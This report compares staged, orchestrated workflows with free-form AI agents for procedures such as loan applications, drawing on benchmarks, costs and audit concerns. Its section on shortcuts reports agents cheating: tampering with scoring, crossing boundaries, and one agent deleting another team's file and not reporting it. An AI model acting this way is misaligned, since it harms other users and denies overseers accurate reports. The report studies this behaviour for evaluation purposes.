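Allowing for customers who change their minds makes a staged workflow much more work to write. If every stage needs its own route back to every earlier one, a procedure with n stages needs n(n − 1)/2 extra routes, which is 10 for the five-stage loan application and 1,485 for the 55-node insurance procedure described earlier. A prompt that contains the whole procedure can cover all of these routes in one sentence, although the model may not follow it.

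Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation*, reduce the writing by extracting flowcharts from past conversations between customers and staff. If conversation i costs cᵢ to process and contains the set of customer intentions Sᵢ, their program looks for the cheapest selection of conversations that together contain every intention:

minimise the sum of cᵢ over the selection, so that the union of the selected Sᵢ is the full set of intentions.

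A small model then goes through the selected conversations and adds a node for each new intention. This covers everything customers ask for, but not every order in which they ask. For example, raising the loan amount is the same intention before and after the risk assessment, but it makes finished work obsolete only if it comes after. Past conversations also show what staff did, which may not be what the rules required.

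### Changed minds and second requests

A workflow can handle a user's change of mind by re-entry, which means returning to an earlier stage and discarding the results that no longer apply. If an applicant raises a loan request from $10,000 to $15,000, the identity check and credit report remain valid, but the income and risk assessments have to run again. The program therefore has to record which results depend on the amount and clear them. Otherwise, the "acceptable" risk level for $10,000 could unlock an approval for $15,000. The same error can occur in Agentforce, where a tool stays available until something resets the variable that unlocked it.

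For the lost card, the program can track its place in each open request separately, as *PolicyGuide* does, so that the card goes through its own procedure while the loan waits. Hong and colleagues' flowcharts loop back to the start for a new request only after finishing the current task. That works for two bookings, but it would leave the lost card usable until the loan is settled, so a program that handles requests one at a time needs a rule for urgent ones.

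A model has to split a message into separate requests, which is hard when the requests overlap. OpenRouter, a service that passes API calls on to many AI providers, describes a customer in its run of the τ²-bench airline test who wants to add three bags to a reservation, change the passenger and upgrade the cabin, all paid for with a gift card. GPT-5.1, working as a free-form agent, made all three changes correctly. A staged agent with separate procedures for bags, passengers and cabins would have to divide up the message, choose an order and remember the gift card throughout.

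When no route fits, the workflow can hand the conversation to a person. This is the safest way to handle a request nobody foresaw, but it uses staff time the company hoped to save. Hong and colleagues' measure of complete path coverage can help estimate before launch how often no route will fit. It is the share of past conversations that follow the flowchart from start to end, with every message matched to a node. If coverage were 85%, about 15% of conversations would need a free reply or a person. The true share would be higher if the model that matches messages to nodes accepts poor matches, and even a matching node can contain bad advice.

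### Less room to look ahead or fix mistakes

A model that sees only the current stage can't warn the applicant that a loan of $15,000 will require payslips two stages later. The applicant finds out after answering another set of questions, and may then decide that $10,000 is enough. Yu and colleagues' banking experiment suggests fixing this by putting the current step at the top of the prompt and leaving the rest visible below it.

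Stages also prevent a model from working around a faulty procedure. If the lender's instructions for lost cards contain an old telephone number, a free-form agent might notice that a newer page gives a different one, but a staged agent will give out the old one. This may partly explain why larger models lost accuracy under step-by-step delivery in Schabert and Peters' tests. But a lender can't easily let an agent ignore faulty instructions without also letting it ignore correct ones.

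### Slower replies

Every model call that chooses a route makes the customer wait. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that an orchestrated insurance conversation took 120.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 52.8 when the whole procedure was in the prompt. The gap was smaller for Zoom support (52.1 seconds against 36.0) and travel booking (64.9 against 55.5). The insurance conversations were also longer, so routing calls don't account for the whole difference.

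When a customer changes their mind, re-entry makes them wait again for each repeated stage. Code-driven transitions avoid most of the added delay, because reading the value "acceptable" from a tool takes almost no time.

### Fixed workflows against single agents outside dialogue

Most of the 19 tasks that Kumar and colleagues tested involve no conversation. They include questions about financial reports, tax calculations, trip planning and work with health records. For each task, the team wrote a Python program that called tools in a planned order. Some of the tools were model calls that received only part of the information. The free-form agent was a *ReAct* loop with the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

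| Task | Accuracy: fixed workflow | Accuracy: free-form loop | Cost per 100 tasks: fixed workflow | Cost per 100 tasks: free-form loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Health records | 0.87 | 0.69 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Retail customers (τ-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
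| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The fixed workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the loop on seven. Those seven were mostly short puzzles, but the loop was also more accurate on the retail conversations, where customers can change their minds, though by only four points.

Besides control, the fixed workflow had the advantage of containing a procedure, which the team deliberately withheld from the loop while giving it the tools. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowing a good sequence of steps, regardless of what enforces it. A further test with hand-tuned prompts and no tools supports this. These prompts averaged 0.56, the same as the loop, and fell to 0.50 when the team disallowed instructions that described workflow-like steps.

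Kumar and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write workflows and revise them based on their failures. On eight of the tasks, the best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-written workflows. This could make workflows much less work to write. On three tasks, though, the automatic methods produced programs that solved the problem by searching the text and never called the tools the designer had supplied. Their answers were usually right, but a lender would not want a workflow that predicts the credit decision without fetching the credit report, so people would still have to inspect generated workflows.

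In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had a model design the workflow, this time a new one for each task. Each workflow divided the work among several agents. They compared this approach with a single agent that had the same computing budget. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Generated workflow | Single agent |
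|---|---|---|
| Questions on long documents (200) | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Questions on financial filings (200) | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| Hardened long-document tasks (150) | 51.6% | 12.3% |

In the original tests, each question concerned one document, so dividing the work gained nothing and added chances for error. The team made the tests harder in ways that included bundling several questions into one task, giving each question its own document, and hiding the right document among decoys. The harder tasks contained more evidence than the model could use effectively at once. The single agent did badly on them, while the workflow could send each part to an agent with a manageable amount to read.

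The 39-point lead calls for some caution because the workflow scored higher on the hardened tasks than on the originals, so the two sets are not on a common scale of difficulty. Guo and colleagues treat the reversal as proof that it can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. They found a smaller lead in a broader test of 44 hardened sets, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.5% with a generated workflow and 30.8% as a single agent with tools. They designed those tasks to need dividing into subtasks, and a larger model might complete more of them as a single agent.

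Ready-made designs for dividing work do less well on ordinary problems. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to run six published multi-agent designs and a single agent three times each on 3,302 reasoning, coding and reading problems. One design beat the single agent by 3.05 points, and the other five trailed it by 1.71 to 8.76. In one of those five, several agents discuss an answer before submitting it. On 371 school mathematics problems, the discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only six. Across all the problems, this design used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

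On a separate test of research with files and web pages, a design that plans the task before executing it scored 46.7%, compared with 37.6% for the single agent. That result comes from only one run, but it is consistent with the results on the hardened documents, because this kind of research can also be split into separate parts.

These results conflict less when we consider where each workflow came from. Kumar and colleagues' programs contained human knowledge of how to do the task, which helped even a capable model. The workflows in the other two studies mainly divided the work, which helped when there was too much for one agent to handle well. Sword Health's triage tree benefits in both ways, since clinicians designed it and it takes up about 120,000 tokens. A lender's five-step procedure easily fits in a prompt, so whether to stage it depends on how useful its gates are, which none of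 these three studies tested.

### Training the procedure into a small model

A company can also remove both the orchestrator and the long prompt by training a small model on the procedure. Dennis and colleagues use a program to choose paths through a flowchart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a conversation for each path, and the team trains a small open-weight model on these conversations. They contain no stage labels, so the model learns the procedure only from examples. In use, its prompt does little more than describe it as a helpful travel or insurance assistant.

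The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model for travel booking and 8-billion-parameter models for the other two procedures. The table gives the share of failed conversations, measured with the same test and threshold as the earlier comparison.

| Design | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the procedure | 5.5% | 11% | 9% |
| Small untrained model with an orchestrator | 4.5% | – | – |
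| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the whole-procedure prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

The 8-billion-parameter models reached 87 to 98% of the whole-procedure prompt's average scores. They also did well with customers who changed their minds, scoring 4.81 out of 5 for this on insurance claims, compared with 4.38 for the orchestrated Claude.

As Dennis and colleagues say, training removes routing failures by construction, but the same small model failed slightly less often with an orchestrator than with training, although its average scores were lower with the orchestrator. An orchestrator around a 3-billion-parameter model also failed far less often than one around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 24% failure rate therefore looks more like a problem with the particular LangGraph system than with orchestration in general.

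The judge may also overrate the small model. In one published conversation that scored 5 for task success, the model recommends visiting Kyoto's Gion Festival in late May or early June, but the festival is in July.

The trained models cost 77 to 249 times less per conversation than the orchestrated Claude, assuming a rented processor that costs $2.50 an hour and is always busy. Renting it for a day costs $60, the price of about 780 orchestrated travel conversations, so a company with 100 customers a day would lose money by switching. Running the model in-house keeps customers' messages away from outside providers, but a company that uses Claude to write the training conversations still has to send its procedure to an outside provider.

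When the procedure changes, the company has to retrain the model. This takes 30 to 50 minutes with eight high-end processors, or three to four hours with one, and includes a check on 50 conversations. The insurance procedure has 2,381 paths even without loops, so 50 conversations can test only about 2% of them. If all 50 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. A lender that had changed a legally required step would need a much larger test.

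Training also removes the part of the system that an auditor could inspect. No program records which step the conversation has reached, and neither the code nor the prompt contains the rule that risk assessment comes before approval. If the applicant asks for $15,000 and gets an approval based on $10,000, the developer can only add examples and retrain. The tests gave the models no tools, so they don't show how often such errors would happen. A lender could still put gates around a trained model's tools, but would then need to write down the rules those gates enforce.

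### How well current models follow procedures alone

Results on the airline part of τ²-bench suggest that free-form agents have reached a plateau. In OpenRouter's results up to 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 leads with 80.0%, a year after its release. Claude Fable 5.1 has 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 78.7%, according to a copy of the table at *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*. Of the 141 entries, 39 are within five points of the top, including models that cost a few cents per task.

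If capability were the main limit, the newest models should be well ahead. Some of the remaining failures probably come from the test. It looks for exact text, so an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the expected figure is 23553, and the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early. Other tasks are too easy to pass, because an agent that does nothing gets full marks when the right response is to refuse a request. The 80% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often these models break or follow the airline's policy.

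On the telecom part of τ²-bench, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, but *PolicyGuide* reports only 38.4% for GPT-5.4 without its verifier. OpenRouter warns that changing the model that plays the customer shifts scores, but a gap of 60 points probably has other causes too. One may be how much the agent reasons before each reply, which made a large difference in the purchasing tests. If the higher figure is right, a well-configured model can achieve most of the verifier's improvement without it.

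At a 98.9% success rate, about 66 of the 6,000 calls that Observe.AI handles each day would still fail. Tests that check the procedure as well as the result, such as *BABA-Bench*, are also less encouraging.

### Models that take shortcuts

A model can know the procedure and still skip part of it to finish sooner. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing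 a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The article also mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

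Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer is a poor guide to a model's rate. General ability isn't enough to predict it either. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Britain's AI Security Institute concluded from its own tests that training techniques substantially shape cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is closer to procedural work, because its shortcuts include skipping verification steps. The 13 models tested on it cheated in 0% to 13.9% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0%.

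These rates show how much a lender's risk could change if it switched to a cheaper model and kept the same prompt. They don't predict how many loans an agent would approve without a risk assessment, because the tests differ from lending and deliberately offer shortcuts. A gate on the approval tool would work the same way with either model, but it would not stop the model from inventing an income figure within a stage, so the choice of model still matters even with a gate.

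### What capability can and cannot replace

Better models can do without the parts of a workflow that help them remember. A strong model can keep track of its place in a short procedure, notice that a changed amount affects the risk assessment, and return to the loan after dealing with the card. With reasoning and a clear rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro managed the purchasing tests without a gate. For a model like that, an orchestrator that dictates each question adds delay and routing errors for little benefit.

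An agent that completes n test conversations without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that an agent skips the risk assessment less than once in 10,000 loans, a lender would need about 30,000 test conversations without a failure, and would have to start again with each new model. A few lines of code that refuse an approval without a risk result can give firmer assurance, because an engineer can read and test them. That assurance covers only the condition written into the code, and holds only if the recorded risk result is genuine.

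A more capable model also cannot supply the outside records that an auditor needs, or a licensed clinician's approval where the law requires one, although a model's accuracy might eventually persuade legislators to change that requirement.

A lender with a strong model could let it handle most of the conversation with the applicant who wants $15,000. The model could block the card first, ask the income questions in any order and explain early that it will need payslips. At the end, the code would only need to prevent a $15,000 approval from being recorded until the risk tool has returned "acceptable" for that amount.
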